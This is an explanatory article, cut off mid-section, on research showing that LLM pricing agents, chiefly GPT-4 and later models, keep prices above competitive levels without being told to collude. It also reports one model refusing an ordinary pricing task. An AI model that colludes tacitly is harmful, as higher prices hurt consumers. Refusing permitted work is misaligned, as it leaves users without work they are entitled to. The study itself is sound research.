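# "Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models": the pricing experiments of Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer

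## What did the study set out to test, and how?

Sara Fish and Yannai Gonczarowski of Harvard University and Ran Shorrer of Penn State University released *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* in March 2024. They reported that two competing pricing programs built on a large language model (LLM), an AI that takes in and produces text, settle on prices well above the competitive level without being instructed to collude. They ran the original experiments mainly on OpenAI's GPT-4, and the latest revision, from August 2026, includes a rerun on the newer GPT-5.2.

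Hotels and airlines have used pricing software for decades, and online marketplaces have spread it to small sellers. A survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) found that more than a third of the vendors of over 1,600 best-selling items sampled on Amazon had automated their prices by 2015. Economists and regulators have long worried about competing sellers' programs learning from each other.

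### How rivals can keep prices high without agreeing

Two shops that sell similar goods would both earn more if both charged more. But each has a reason to undercut the other, because a small price cut takes customers from it. If the shops compete only once, undercutting should push prices down until neither could earn more by changing its own price alone. Economists call this the Bertrand–Nash price, or simply the competitive price. The monopoly price, which a single owner of both shops would charge, maximises their combined profit.

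Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) opens with two widget merchants who meet in a tavern and consider fixing their prices, the kind of deal that US law has banned for more than a century. But merchants who compete day after day may not need a deal to keep prices high, because they can watch each other's prices and respond. If each expects the other to answer a price cut with cuts of its own, then a cut raises profit for a day but lowers it over the following days, so both may prefer to leave prices high. This is tacit collusion, which antitrust law mostly doesn't prohibit because it involves no agreement. Merchants who keep prices high while their rival does, and lower them when the rival makes a cut, are using a reward-punishment strategy.

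### What Q-learning had shown, and the doubts about it

Calvano and colleagues tested whether software could arrive at such a strategy unaided. They used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a table with one entry for each combination of a situation and an action. In their simulated market, the situation was the pair of prices the two firms had charged in the previous period, and the action was one of 15 possible prices, which makes 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each period, the program changes the entry it just used to a weighted average of the old value and a new estimate, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best entry for the next situation. It usually picks the price with the highest value but sometimes picks at random, less often as time goes on.

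Once trained, pairs of these programs earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing firms. The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their old prices after five to seven periods. The program that cut first ended up worse off in more than 95 per cent of cases. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, or put little weight on future profits, most of the extra profit disappeared, as expected if the prospect of punishment was keeping prices high.

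For Calvano and colleagues, that punishment justifies the word "collusion", because high prices alone could come from programs that have failed to find the best price. Fish and colleagues use the word more broadly. They define "autonomous algorithmic collusion" as supracompetitive outcomes (prices or profits above the competitive level) that algorithms produce although no human designed them to.

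Many economists doubted that the Q-learning result would carry over to real markets, partly because the programs took so long to learn. With mid-range settings, they needed about 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour stabilised. *Algorithmic Collusion*, a paper on deep learning and pricing, calculates that this would take more than three years at 30 price changes an hour, the fastest rate Amazon's interface allowed. Training the programs in advance only partly solves the problem. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time.

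Rivals might also exploit a Q-learning program. In *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) built an attacker that first maps how a trained program responds to each price and then steers it. In a market modelled on that of Calvano and colleagues, the attacker earned 0.363 per period and the program it targeted earned 0.229. Calvano and colleagues, by contrast, had found very little scope for exploiting the programs once they were trained. The two simulations differ in costs and in the set of available prices, which may explain part of the difference in results.

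Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel went further in *Artificial Collusion*, a 2022 working paper since published in *Management Science*. They pointed out that the simulations commit both firms to the same algorithm, started at the same moment with the same settings, yet they found that the first alternative pricing rule they tried outperformed it. They argued that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise that closely.

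Slowness is a weaker objection than it was in 2020. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) shows that a more advanced learning algorithm, soft actor-critic, can reach collusive prices much faster than Q-learning in the same stylised market, though only in a subset of runs. The dependence on the choice of algorithm still looks just as serious, since *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) finds that another widely used learning algorithm, PPO, moves towards the competitive price.

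Fish and colleagues started from the two older objections, slow training and vulnerability to rivals, and asked whether an AI without those limits would also price above the competitive level. An LLM is already trained on a huge body of text, so a firm can use it in a market the model has never encountered. The researchers also argued that LLMs cope well with many environments and kinds of opponent. That claim rests on LLMs' record in other tasks, since the main experiment does not include a rival built to exploit the agents.

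### The simulated market

Each run of the experiment puts two firms in competition for 300 periods. A pricing agent, meaning here a program that asks an LLM for a price, acts for each firm. In every period:

1. Both agents set a price, neither seeing the other's current choice.
2. The simulator works out how many units each firm sells and what it earns.
3. Each agent receives both prices, along with its own firm's sales and profit but not its rival's.

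The agents can communicate only through their prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer also made sure that OpenAI would not train on the agents' queries, because such training could in principle have carried information from one agent to the other.

The market is the one Calvano and colleagues used, with two scaling factors added. Firm $i$, charging price $p_i$, sells

$$q_i = \beta\,\frac{e^{(a_i - p_i/\alpha)/\mu}}{\sum_{j} e^{(a_j - p_j/\alpha)/\mu} + e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

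units, where the sum runs over both firms, and earns a profit of

$$\pi_i = (p_i - \alpha c_i)\,q_i.$$

This is a logit demand model, a standard way to describe how buyers choose among similar products. Both firms' products have quality $a_i = 2$, and the appeal of buying neither is $a_0 = 0$. The parameter $\mu$, set to 0.25, measures how different the products seem to buyers. The closer $\mu$ is to zero, the more readily buyers switch over a small price gap. Each unit costs $c_i = 1$ to make, before scaling.

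The scaling factors do not change the economics. Setting $\beta = 100$ turns sales of 0.804 into 80.4 units, a figure the authors thought an LLM would handle more naturally. The currency unit $\alpha$ is 1, 3.2 or 10. When it is 10, as in a third of the runs, the product costs 10 to make and every benchmark price is ten times higher than when $\alpha$ is 1. The unit would not affect an ordinary pricing algorithm, but it might affect an LLM trained on human text. The authors divide the results by $\alpha$ before comparing them, and the prices below are on that common scale.

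Suppose both firms charge 1.925, almost exactly the monopoly price. The exponent for each is (2 − 1.925)/0.25 = 0.3, and $e^{0.3}$ is about 1.35. Each firm therefore sells 100 × 1.35/(1.35 + 1.35 + 1), or about 36.5 units, at a margin of 0.925, for a profit of about 33.75. The same arithmetic gives the other cases:

| Prices (firm A, firm B) | Units sold (A, B) | Profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.925, 1.925 (monopoly) | 36.5, 36.5 | 33.75, 33.75 |
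| 1.70, 1.925 (A undercuts) | 58.6, 23.8 | 41.0, 22.0 |
| 1.473, 1.473 (competitive) | 47.1, 47.1 | 22.3, 22.3 |

Firm A gains about 7.2 in the period when it cuts its price to 1.70. If the cut brings both firms down to the competitive price, A then earns about 11.5 less in every later period than if it had left its price alone. If the price war lasts for ever, undercutting is worthwhile only for a firm that values next period's profit at less than roughly 40 per cent of this period's. Calvano and colleagues give about the same threshold. At the monopoly price, about 27 of every 100 potential customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the competitive price.

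The agents do not receive the demand formula, so they have to infer from past sales how buyers respond to prices.

### The pricing agents and their instructions

An agent makes one call to the LLM per period. The prompt, which is the text that goes into the LLM, has five parts:

- **Prompt prefix:** the opening instructions, and the part that the authors vary between treatments.
- **Market information:** the cost per unit and a price ceiling. The ceiling takes the form of a statement that no customer would pay more than a given amount, which is 2.34 times the monopoly price, and its purpose is to deter wildly high prices.
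- **Market history:** both firms' prices and the agent's own sales and profit for up to the last 100 periods.
- **Plans and insights:** two short files that the LLM wrote in the previous period.
- **Output instructions:** a template that asks for observations, new plans, new insights and, last, a price.

The two files are needed because an LLM keeps no memory between calls. Apart from the raw figures in the market history, the agent carries forward only what it writes in these files. Fish and colleagues print a sample prompt from a run with a different prefix from those in the main experiment. By period 10 of that run, the agent had written in its insights file that pricing slightly below the competitor had earned the most, and had warned against dropping prices very low. In its plans file, it proposed staying 0.25 to 0.50 under the competitor while gathering more data.

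What the instructions omit matters as much to what the experiment can show as what they include. They don't suggest that the agent cooperate with its competitor, retaliate against price cuts or avoid price wars. They don't indicate that the competitor is a machine, let alone one running on the same LLM. They also give no end date, which matters in theory because a seller who knows which period is the last has no reason to hold back from undercutting its competitor in that period, and can then lose the incentive to hold back in earlier periods too.

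The main experiment uses two prefixes, P1 and P2. Both open with the same text, in which the "TOP PRIORITY" is to set prices that maximise the user's profit in the long run, and both then include an instruction to explore many different pricing strategies. P1 also repeats the profit goal and includes the line "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". P2 instead includes an invitation to consider "possibly risky or aggressive options" as a way to gather data, a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and an instruction to settle on a strategy only when confident that no other would earn more.

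A shopkeeper could plausibly write either prompt, and neither mentions coordination. Unlike P1, P2 mentions undercutting, encourages risk and advises against settling early. Comparing the two can therefore show that wording matters, but not which phrase is responsible. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer ran the market 21 times with both firms on P1 and 21 times with both on P2, with seven runs of each for every currency unit, in December 2023 and January 2024.

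### Why GPT-4

Fish and colleagues first tested each LLM as the only seller, because if a model couldn't price sensibly without competitors, its high prices in a competitive market might just be mistakes. They ran each of five LLMs three times, for 300 periods per run, and checked whether prices in the last 100 periods stayed close to the most profitable level. The prompt prefix contained only the text that P1 and P2 share. The most profitable price is about 1.80 for a firm selling one product. A firm selling both products would charge 1.92, because it keeps some of the customers who leave one product for the other.

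GPT-4 (version 0613) reached the right price in all three runs. After the first 100 periods, it captured at least 99 per cent of the possible profit in 96 per cent of periods. None of the other four models reached the right price in any run. Claude Instant settled on a stable but wrong price every time. GPT-3.5 settled in one run of three, also on a wrong price, and Llama 2 Chat 13B never produced output in the required format. Claude 2.1 completed only one run; in the other two it declined the task within the first six periods, once on the ground that pricing advice might "take advantage of consumers".

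All five models are now obsolete, and LLM agents are no longer as clumsy as the early ones were. In an April 2025 talk, Fish and colleagues showed a 2023 attempt in which GPT-4 issued a command to set the price to the letter C.

Later in 2024 the authors returned to the single-seller market to test how much the notes contributed. GPT-4 reached the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it kept both files, its plans and its insights. When the authors erased both files after every period, it reached that price in 6 of 12 runs, even though the prompt still held 100 periods of prices and profits. It succeeded in all 12 runs with only its plans and in 11 of 12 with only its insights.

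## What prices did the agents reach, how did prompt wording change them, and why?

Under both prompts, GPT-4 agents kept prices and profits above the competitive level. Fish and colleagues averaged the results over the last 50 of the 300 periods, after the agents had had time to explore. When both firms used P2, the average price was 1.689, a little under halfway from the competitive price of 1.473 to the monopoly price of 1.925. Each firm earned an average of 28.6 per period, slightly more than halfway from the competitive profit of 22.3 to the monopoly profit of 33.75.

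P1 led to higher prices (p < 0.00001, comparing one firm from each run). Some P1 runs ended above the monopoly price, and the two firms' combined profit came close to the most a monopolist could earn.

Profits could stay near the maximum even when prices exceeded the monopoly level, because profit changes little around its peak. If both firms charge 2.00, each sells 33.3 units at a margin of 1.00 and earns 33.3, about 1 per cent less than at the monopoly price. The effect on buyers is larger, with a third of potential customers buying nothing, up from 27 per cent at the monopoly price.

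The overshooting is also hard to explain if the agents collude skilfully. Suppose one of those firms cuts its price from 2.00 to 1.925. The firm that cut earns 37.3 if its rival does nothing. If the rival matches the cut, both earn 33.75, which is still more than before. Fear of a matching cut therefore gives neither firm a reason to stay at 2.00. Only fear of a harsher response could justify that price, and error seems at least as likely an explanation.

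### Testing what the wording did

Unlike P1, P2 includes a reminder that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Perhaps P2 agents priced lower simply because of this information. This is plausible because the economists Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found that Q-learning programs price quite differently when given the information that demand falls as price rises.

In September 2025, Fish and colleagues tested whether agents knew that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. They asked new agents with no market history or notes, and agents on each prompt answered yes 20 times out of 20. P1 agents therefore already knew this, but they may have given it little weight when choosing a price. The test doesn't rule out that the reminder worked by drawing attention to undercutting.

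The economist Joseph Harrington suggested the idea for a third prompt, P3. It differs from P2 only in its goal, which still tells the agent to seek profit over many periods but adds that it should always prefer earlier profit to later profit. In theory, this should lower prices, because a seller who cares less about later profit has less to fear from retaliation. People in an earlier laboratory experiment had behaved roughly as the theory predicts.

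Although P3 played down the future, the LLM agents' average price over 12 runs was 1.685, almost the same as under P2, and profit was 28.3. A randomly chosen P3 plans file was 1.7 times as likely as a P2 file to discuss price wars, the opposite of what the theory would suggest. Fish and colleagues speculate that mentioning the future, even to play it down, made the model focus on it.

P3 is a fairly weak test of the theory, though, because it doesn't specify how much less later profit is worth. A firm that valued next period's profit at 90 per cent of this period's would satisfy the wording. That is far above the threshold of roughly 40 per cent, so the threat of a lasting price war would still give the firm good reason to keep its price unchanged. The agents' unchanged price suggests that a mild instruction may not fix the problem, but it doesn't show that they ignore incentives a rational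 seller would respond to.

### What the agents wrote about price wars

The plans files let economists see the agents' reasoning, which they can rarely do with human sellers. Across the 42 runs, the files contain 88,419 sentences, counting each bulleted item as a sentence. Fish and colleagues found 239 sentences containing "price war" or "pricing war". P1 agents wrote 59.8 per cent of these, although they wrote slightly fewer sentences overall.

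An agent that mentions a price war could be planning to start one. To check, the researchers used a second OpenAI model to turn each sentence into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. They then compared each sentence's list with two reference points, one averaged from four sentences about avoiding a price war and the other from four about starting one. Of the 239 sentences, 221 were closer to the reference point for avoiding a price war.

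The agents therefore almost always described price wars as a danger, but they seldom mentioned them. Only 239 sentences, about one in 370, refer to a price war by name. The 42 runs produced about 25,200 plans files (two agents, 300 periods each), so at most one file in a hundred contains such a sentence. Concern about price wars could have affected prices more widely only if it also influenced the agents when they didn't write about it.

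A broader analysis grouped all 88,419 sentences into 20 clusters by meaning and compared how often each cluster appeared under each prompt. Plans about undercutting the competitor were the most skewed towards P2, and plans about keeping prices within the same profitable range were the most skewed towards P1.

### Changing the notes to see whether prices follow

What an LLM writes before it acts need not be what drives the action. Fish and colleagues therefore devised a method they call implantation, which exploits the fact that an experimenter can rewind a software agent and change its notes:

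1. They picked three sentences from P1 plans that were especially close to the "avoid a price war" reference. One of them advises against drastic price drops because these risk an "unhealthy price war".
2. They went back to the main experiment and restored an agent to its state just before one of periods 2 to 13, with the market history intact.
3. They replaced the agent's plans with one of the sentences and erased its insights, which might have contradicted the new plan.
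4. They let the agent set its next price and compared it with the price it had set at that point in the original run.

Repeating this for three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons. A second round used four sentences about undercutting the competitor and gave 4,032 comparisons. The table shows the average change in price.

| Text put into the plans | All runs | P1 runs | P2 runs |
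|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a price war | +0.039 | +0.020 | +0.058 |
| Undercut the competitor | −0.038 | −0.050 | −0.025 |

Fish and colleagues put each overall effect at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and cost. Measured against the two-firm monopoly price of 1.925, each effect is closer to 4 per cent.

Erasing the insights may have caused some of each change. But the erasure and the histories were the same in both rounds, so the erasure can't easily explain the difference of 0.077 between the two results. The agents' notes affect their prices in the direction a human reader would expect.

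Prices were higher after a price-war warning than after an undercutting plan, by 0.070 in P1 runs and 0.083 in P2 runs, so agents on both prompts responded to the change of text by similar amounts. But the original P1 prices were closer to those that followed a price-war warning, while the original P2 prices were closer to those that followed an undercutting plan. The researchers conclude that P1 already disposes an agent to avoid price wars even when its notes don't mention them.

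That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. All three price-war sentences also contain an instruction about pricing. Two advise against drastic price drops, and the third advises against constant undercutting. An agent with no concept of retaliation would also raise its price if it followed the instruction. A warning that described the danger of retaliation without advising on price would have been a better test of motive.

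The effect's size and timing also limit how much it can explain. An increase of 0.039 is less than a fifth of the gap between the competitive price and the P2 average. The effect might build up if both agents kept such notes for many periods, but the implantation experiment measured only the next price. It also covered only periods 2 to 13, when the agents had barely begun to explore, whereas the main results come from periods 251 to 300.

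### Do the agents punish price cuts?

Fear of a price war makes sense only if rivals do respond to price cuts. Fish and colleagues looked for such responses with a regression, which estimates how an agent's price moves with the previous period's prices:

$$p_t = k + \gamma\, p_{t-1} + \delta\, r_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

$p_t$ is a firm's price in period $t$, and $r_{t-1}$ is its rival's price one period earlier. The constant $k$ differs for each firm in each run, to allow for its usual price level, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the price that the equation doesn't explain. The data come from periods 101 to 300.

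The coefficient on the rival's last price, $\delta$, was 0.103 under P1 and 0.022 under P2. When the rival's last price was 0.10 lower, a P1 agent's next price was about 0.010 lower and a P2 agent's about 0.002 lower. The coefficient on the agent's own last price, $\gamma$, was 0.484 under P1 and 0.280 under P2, so about half of any departure from a P1 agent's usual price carried over to the next period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer interpret this as a strategy of rewards and punishments that fade over several periods and are stronger under P1, where prices were higher and agents mentioned price wars more.

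The estimates support that reading only weakly. The P2 coefficient is significant only at the 10 per cent level. The difference between the two prompts may be real, but at 0.081, with a standard error of about 0.048 if the samples are independent, it is not significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

A more serious problem is that sellers who never punish anyone also follow their rivals' prices. When one firm cuts its price, its rival's most profitable price for today falls too. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) calculated that, between the competitive and monopoly prices in the same market, a firm that cares only about current profit lowers its price by 0.36 to 0.44 for every 1.00 that its rival's price falls. Both GPT-4 coefficients are well below that range. Tran and Yu also ran the experiment with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, telling it that future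 profit did not count. Its coefficient was 0.21, higher than GPT-4's, even though an agent with that goal has no reason to punish.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the two-prompt experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 and also did not find the link between steep responses and high prices. P1 again gave higher prices than P2, but the coefficient on the rival's price was larger under P2 (0.165, against 0.077 under P1). However, the DeepSeek agents settled early, so the regression may mostly describe prices that had stopped moving.

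A direct test is to force one firm to cut its price and observe how its rival responds, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learning. Tran and Yu copied a running market, made one firm in the copy cut its price by 10 per cent for one period, and compared the other firm's next price with its price in the undisturbed original. They did not test GPT-4. With GPT-5.2 on P1, the rival lowered its price by 1.01 for every 1.00 of the cut, whereas a firm maximizing only current profit would have lowered it by 0.37. When they told GPT-5.2 to pursue only current profit, it responded less strongly.

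At least one LLM therefore responds to price cuts in a way that could deter them. Yet only two of the eight GPT-5.2 sessions reached prices near the monopoly level, and average profit was not significantly above the competitive level. The gpt-oss models also wrote about price wars at times, but when a rival cut its price, they lowered theirs no more than an ordinary profit-seeking seller would, so an agent's notes about retaliation are a poor guide to whether it will retaliate.

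### Could the high prices be a failure to learn?

A different explanation for high prices, from research on Q-learning, is that the programs may have failed to discover that a lower price would earn more. Calvano and colleagues call this "spurious" collusion and discussed it in *Algorithmic Collusion: Genuine or Spurious?* (2023).

They showed that the way a program explores can determine whether it learns to collude or merely gets stuck at a high price. In one set of simulations, each unit cost 1 to make and the monopoly price was 2. The programs had no memory of past prices, so they could not punish rivals, and collusion was impossible. Programs that explored by picking prices at random ended up at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Others started with inflated estimates of what every price would earn and moved on from a price when it earned less than estimated. These programs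 still settled on prices far above cost.

Abada and Lambin reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* (2023), which studied programs that trade electricity stored in batteries. They found that imperfect exploration could produce apparent collusion even if the programs weren't very sophisticated. In *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel raise a different objection, that Q-learning can find genuinely collusive strategies but does so too slowly to matter to a firm's profits.

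Even the punishment that Calvano and colleagues observed in 2020 is now in dispute. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in the same market and saw the same pattern: one program cut its price, the other cut in response, and prices recovered. The single-period cut used in the original test lost money in 92 per cent of pairs. But the best possible departure from the high price, calculated separately for each pair, raised profit by 17.5 per cent on average. The rival also cut its price when a program was forced to raise its own, which is hard to explain if the rival's cuts are meant to punish undercutting.

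Fish and colleagues can partly answer this objection with their single-seller test. GPT-4 reliably found the most profitable price when it had no competitor, so it could learn from sales figures and was not just prone to pricing too high. But a lone seller's most profitable price doesn't change. With a competitor, the sales from any given price also depend on what the other firm does, and an agent has to try lower prices often enough to separate the effect of its own price from the effect of its competitor's. The single-seller runs also used only the text that P1 and P2 share, so they can't rule out that P1's additional wording discouraged useful experiments.

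P1 might well have discouraged agents from testing lower prices, since doing so can look like one of the unprofitable actions it warns against. Agents given P2, which encourages risk-taking, priced lower and wrote more about exploring. Poor exploration under P1 would produce the same difference between the prompts as a fear of price wars.

The implantation result counts somewhat against the purely mechanical version of the objection, because a Q-learning program has no written plans that could change its price. It doesn't settle whether an LLM agent keeps its price high to avoid retaliation or because it has stopped searching for a more profitable one. In either case, an instruction to avoid drastic price drops would keep the agent from trying low prices.

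Those two explanations don't cover every possibility. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues prove that near-monopoly prices can arise when neither seller makes threats and both pursue their own revenue. In their model, one seller commits to a learning algorithm that does at least as well over time as the best single fixed price. The other seller then chooses a pricing strategy to suit that algorithm. Prices rise even if this strategy is only roughly optimal and never responds to the first seller's prices.

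## Does the result hold with other models and markets, and what weakens it?

The main experiment used one model in a market with two identical firms and perfectly predictable demand. Fish and colleagues began relaxing those conditions in early 2024, and other researchers have since changed the model, the number of sellers and the way the agents work. Prices are high in most of these tests, but how high depends heavily on the model, the instructions and the data the agents receive.

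### The authors' own checks

To make demand uncertain, Fish and colleagues randomly varied the appeal of buying nothing between −0.05 and 0.05. They also warned in the prompt that the same price might earn different profits on different days. Prices stayed above the competitive level in 21 runs with each prompt, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2. But the disturbance was mild, moving each firm's sales by 5 or 6 per cent when both charge the monopoly price and by about 1 per cent when both charge the competitive price. The agents also still saw each other's exact prices, so neither could mistake the other's price cut for weak demand.

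In another test, one firm sold a better product, with a quality of 2.75 against its rival's 2. Both firms still charged and earned more than they would in competition, and the firm with the better product charged and earned more than the other.

The researchers then paired a P1 agent with a P2 agent. Both priced above the competitive level, but the P2 agent charged less and earned more. The P1 agent also charged less than P1 agents did against each other. A firm using P1 therefore does well only if its rival prices high too. It is less clear whether the firm would gain by switching to P2, because two P1 agents together earned close to the monopoly profit.

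In February 2026, Fish and colleagues did 21 runs of P1 on GPT-5.2, set to a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, about 70 per cent of the way from competition to monopoly, and the average profit was 27.19, about 43 per cent of the way, though they describe both as about halfway. The median price was 1.72 (55 per cent) and the median profit was 29.19 (60 per cent).

If both firms had charged a steady 1.79, each would have earned about 32.5. Prices must therefore have varied a good deal between runs, between firms or over time. A few runs with very high prices would explain why the mean price is above the median price while the mean profit is below the median profit. GPT-4 agents on P2 had charged less (1.689) and earned more (28.6), so GPT-5.2 still sets high prices but earns less from them. This is consistent with Tran and Yu's GPT-5.2 sessions, in which average profit was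 not significantly above the competitive level. The rerun did not include P2, so we can't tell from it whether prompt wording affects GPT-5.2 as much as it affected GPT-4.

### Auctions

Fish and colleagues also tested a repeated auction in which the higher of two bidders wins and pays its own bid. Both bidders value the item equally. If they compete, both bid its full value and earn nothing. If both kept their bids near zero and won equally often, each would earn almost half the item's value per auction.

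The two prompts differed in a single clause, which makes this a cleaner test of wording than P1 against P2. Over 12 runs of each prompt, agents reminded that lower bids mean higher profits for the winner earned an average of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, while those reminded that higher bids win more often earned 0.6 per cent. The average winning bid was therefore about 77 per cent of the item's value with the first reminder and about 99 per cent with the second. GPT-4 kept prices high under both prompts in the pricing experiment, but here changing one clause brought its bids very close to the competitive level.

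### Other models

In Garra's rerun with DeepSeek-V3.1, 76 per cent of the 21 runs with prompt P1 finished above the competitive price, though only about 5 per cent finished above the monopoly price. With prompt P2, only 29 per cent of runs finished above the competitive price, and the average price was below it. In the seven P2 runs with a currency unit of 1, the agents undercut each other to an average price of 1.398. Two firms charging that would each earn about 19, less than the 22.3 they would earn at the competitive price.

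Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, with two co-authors, have since built EconEvals, a set of tests for LLM agents in economic settings. Fish and colleagues report that various models, including some of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models, tend to price above the competitive level to varying degrees.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) shows how much models can differ. Lee put four sellers in the same kind of market and gave each a shortened version of P1, along with the last 20 periods of prices and a brief memory. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. The table gives the results over 20 runs of 200 periods in which all four sellers used the same model. The "monopoly gain" is the extra profit that a monopoly would make compared with competing firms.

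| Model | Average price | Share of monopoly gain | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1.91 | 79% | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini | 2.29 | 72% | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% | 14 of 20 |
| GPT | 2.62 | −15% | 0 of 20 |

GPT captured none of the gain, but buyers did not benefit. In 14 of its 20 runs, prices drifted so far above the monopoly level that the sellers lost too many customers. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting (GPT-5 nano, in OpenAI's case), so the table doesn't rank the companies' best models. A model that lets prices drift this high might well have failed the single-seller test that Fish and colleagues used to choose GPT-4.

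How these prices settled also bears on whether fear of retaliation explains them. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 periods and mostly stopped moving, but in four of the all-Gemini runs they stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half the competitive profit.

After period 30, Gemini agents responded to a rival's new undercut by cutting their own price in the next period only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude agents only 18 per cent. Yet Lee calculates that a seller that drops to 1.50 while the other three stay at the monopoly price raises its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 (Lee does not scale sales up by 100). Since retaliation was so rare, it seems more likely that prices stayed high in later periods because agents had stopped experimenting than because the threat of retaliation deterred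 them. But Claude and Gemini agents answered about half of new undercuts in the first 30 periods, so early retaliation may have helped set the price level.

### More sellers and less similar sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested whether prices stay high when there are more sellers or the sellers are less alike. They used an open model, a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each condition ten times. The prompt gave each agent a discount factor, the weight to put on next period's profit relative to this period's. Each run stopped after 1,000 periods, or earlier if all prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 periods.

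Two patient agents, with a discount factor of 0.95, charged 1.80 on average, 22 per cent above the competitive price of 1.47. Two agents with a discount factor of zero averaged the competitive price. Fish and colleagues' prompt P3, which only stated a preference for earlier profit, had barely changed GPT-4's prices. The difference between the models may explain this, but an explicit discount factor may also affect prices more than a vague preference does.

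With three patient sellers the average price rose to 2.00. It was 1.63 with four, and with five the sellers never settled within 1,000 periods. Keppo and colleagues report these prices as 36, 11 and 3 per cent above the competitive level, but they measure all of them against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Extra sellers lower the competitive price. Solving the same demand model for each number of sellers gives a different picture:

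| Sellers | Average price | Competitive price | Rise above competitive price | Share of the way to monopoly price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 73% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 100% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 42% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 26% |

Adding sellers beyond three weakens the effect, but five sellers still charged noticeably more than competing firms would. The five-seller figure is the average of the lowest price in the final period, so the typical price was higher. Three sellers charged exactly their monopoly price of 2.00, though the agents could also have settled on it because it is a round number.

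Differences between the two sellers had a clearer effect. When a patient agent faced one with a discount factor of zero, prices were 10 per cent above the competitive level instead of 22. When one agent could not see the other's past prices, prices were 7 per cent above that level. When an LLM agent faced a trained Q-learning program, prices never settled and ended 2 per cent above the competitive level, or 8 per cent if the program kept learning. But when the 32-billion-parameter model was paired with a 14-billion-parameter one, prices were still 21 per cent above the competitive level, although they took more than twice as long to settle.

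Lee found no clear evidence that mixing models from different companies reduces collusion on average. Mixed markets captured 31 per cent of the monopoly gain, compared with 40 per cent for same-model markets, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they varied different things among the sellers. Keppo and colleagues got their large price reductions by changing an agent's goal, its information or its type of algorithm. An agent that puts no weight on future profit has no reason not to undercut, and an agent that can't see its rival's prices can't tell when to respond to a cut. In Lee's markets, every seller had the same long-run goal and saw every price, and only the underlying LLM differed. The closest test in Keppo and colleagues paired a larger model with a smaller one, and it hardly lowered prices either.

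Lee's average also combines effects in opposite directions. Two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers captured 73 per cent of the gain, compared with an average of 48 per cent in the two same-model markets. Gemini's high opening price seems to have led the others to raise theirs. Two Claude and two DeepSeek sellers captured 33 per cent, compared with a same-model average of 52 per cent. With one seller from each company, the sellers captured only 2 per cent. These patterns are only suggestive, because none of the individual effects remains significant in Lee's main test after correction for seven comparisons.

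In two comparisons, the cheaper sellers benefited from their rivals' high prices and earned more than those rivals did. When Gemini and DeepSeek sellers shared a market, the Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek sellers 1.79, and DeepSeek earned more. P2 agents had likewise earned more than the P1 agents they undercut.

### How the agent receives data and sets prices

A firm can also use the same LLM in different ways. *How language model agents reshape price competition* compares several of these, mainly in a more competitive market where the products are identical, the cheapest seller takes every customer, and the competitive price is close to cost. Agents that read the raw history of both sellers' prices and set one price per period, as in Fish and colleagues' design, still kept prices high.

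A cheaper design calls the LLM only once every 25 periods. The agent reads a summary of its own past profits and returns a list of possible prices with a probability for each, and a program draws each period's price from that list. When two such agents faced each other, prices moved towards the competitive level. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer argue that this happens because agents reading summaries search for a price by trial and error, and each failed attempt at a high price makes them less likely to try one again. With raw histories, they argue, agents can easily notice and maintain a shared high price.

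This comparison changes the data, the form of the answer and the time between calls at once, so we can't tell from it how much each contributes. Keppo and colleagues' result with unequal data suggests that seeing the rival's prices matters a good deal by itself.

A summary doesn't always lead to competition, either. In one mixed market, an agent with raw histories faced an agent that updated its price probabilities every period and couldn't see its rival's prices. The first agent set a high price, and the second learned to price just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win back customers. Both agents' prices could stay well above cost this way without stabilizing.

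### Can instructions or penalties bring prices down?

If a line in a prompt can raise prices, a line against collusion might lower them. Three teams have tried this, with conflicting results.

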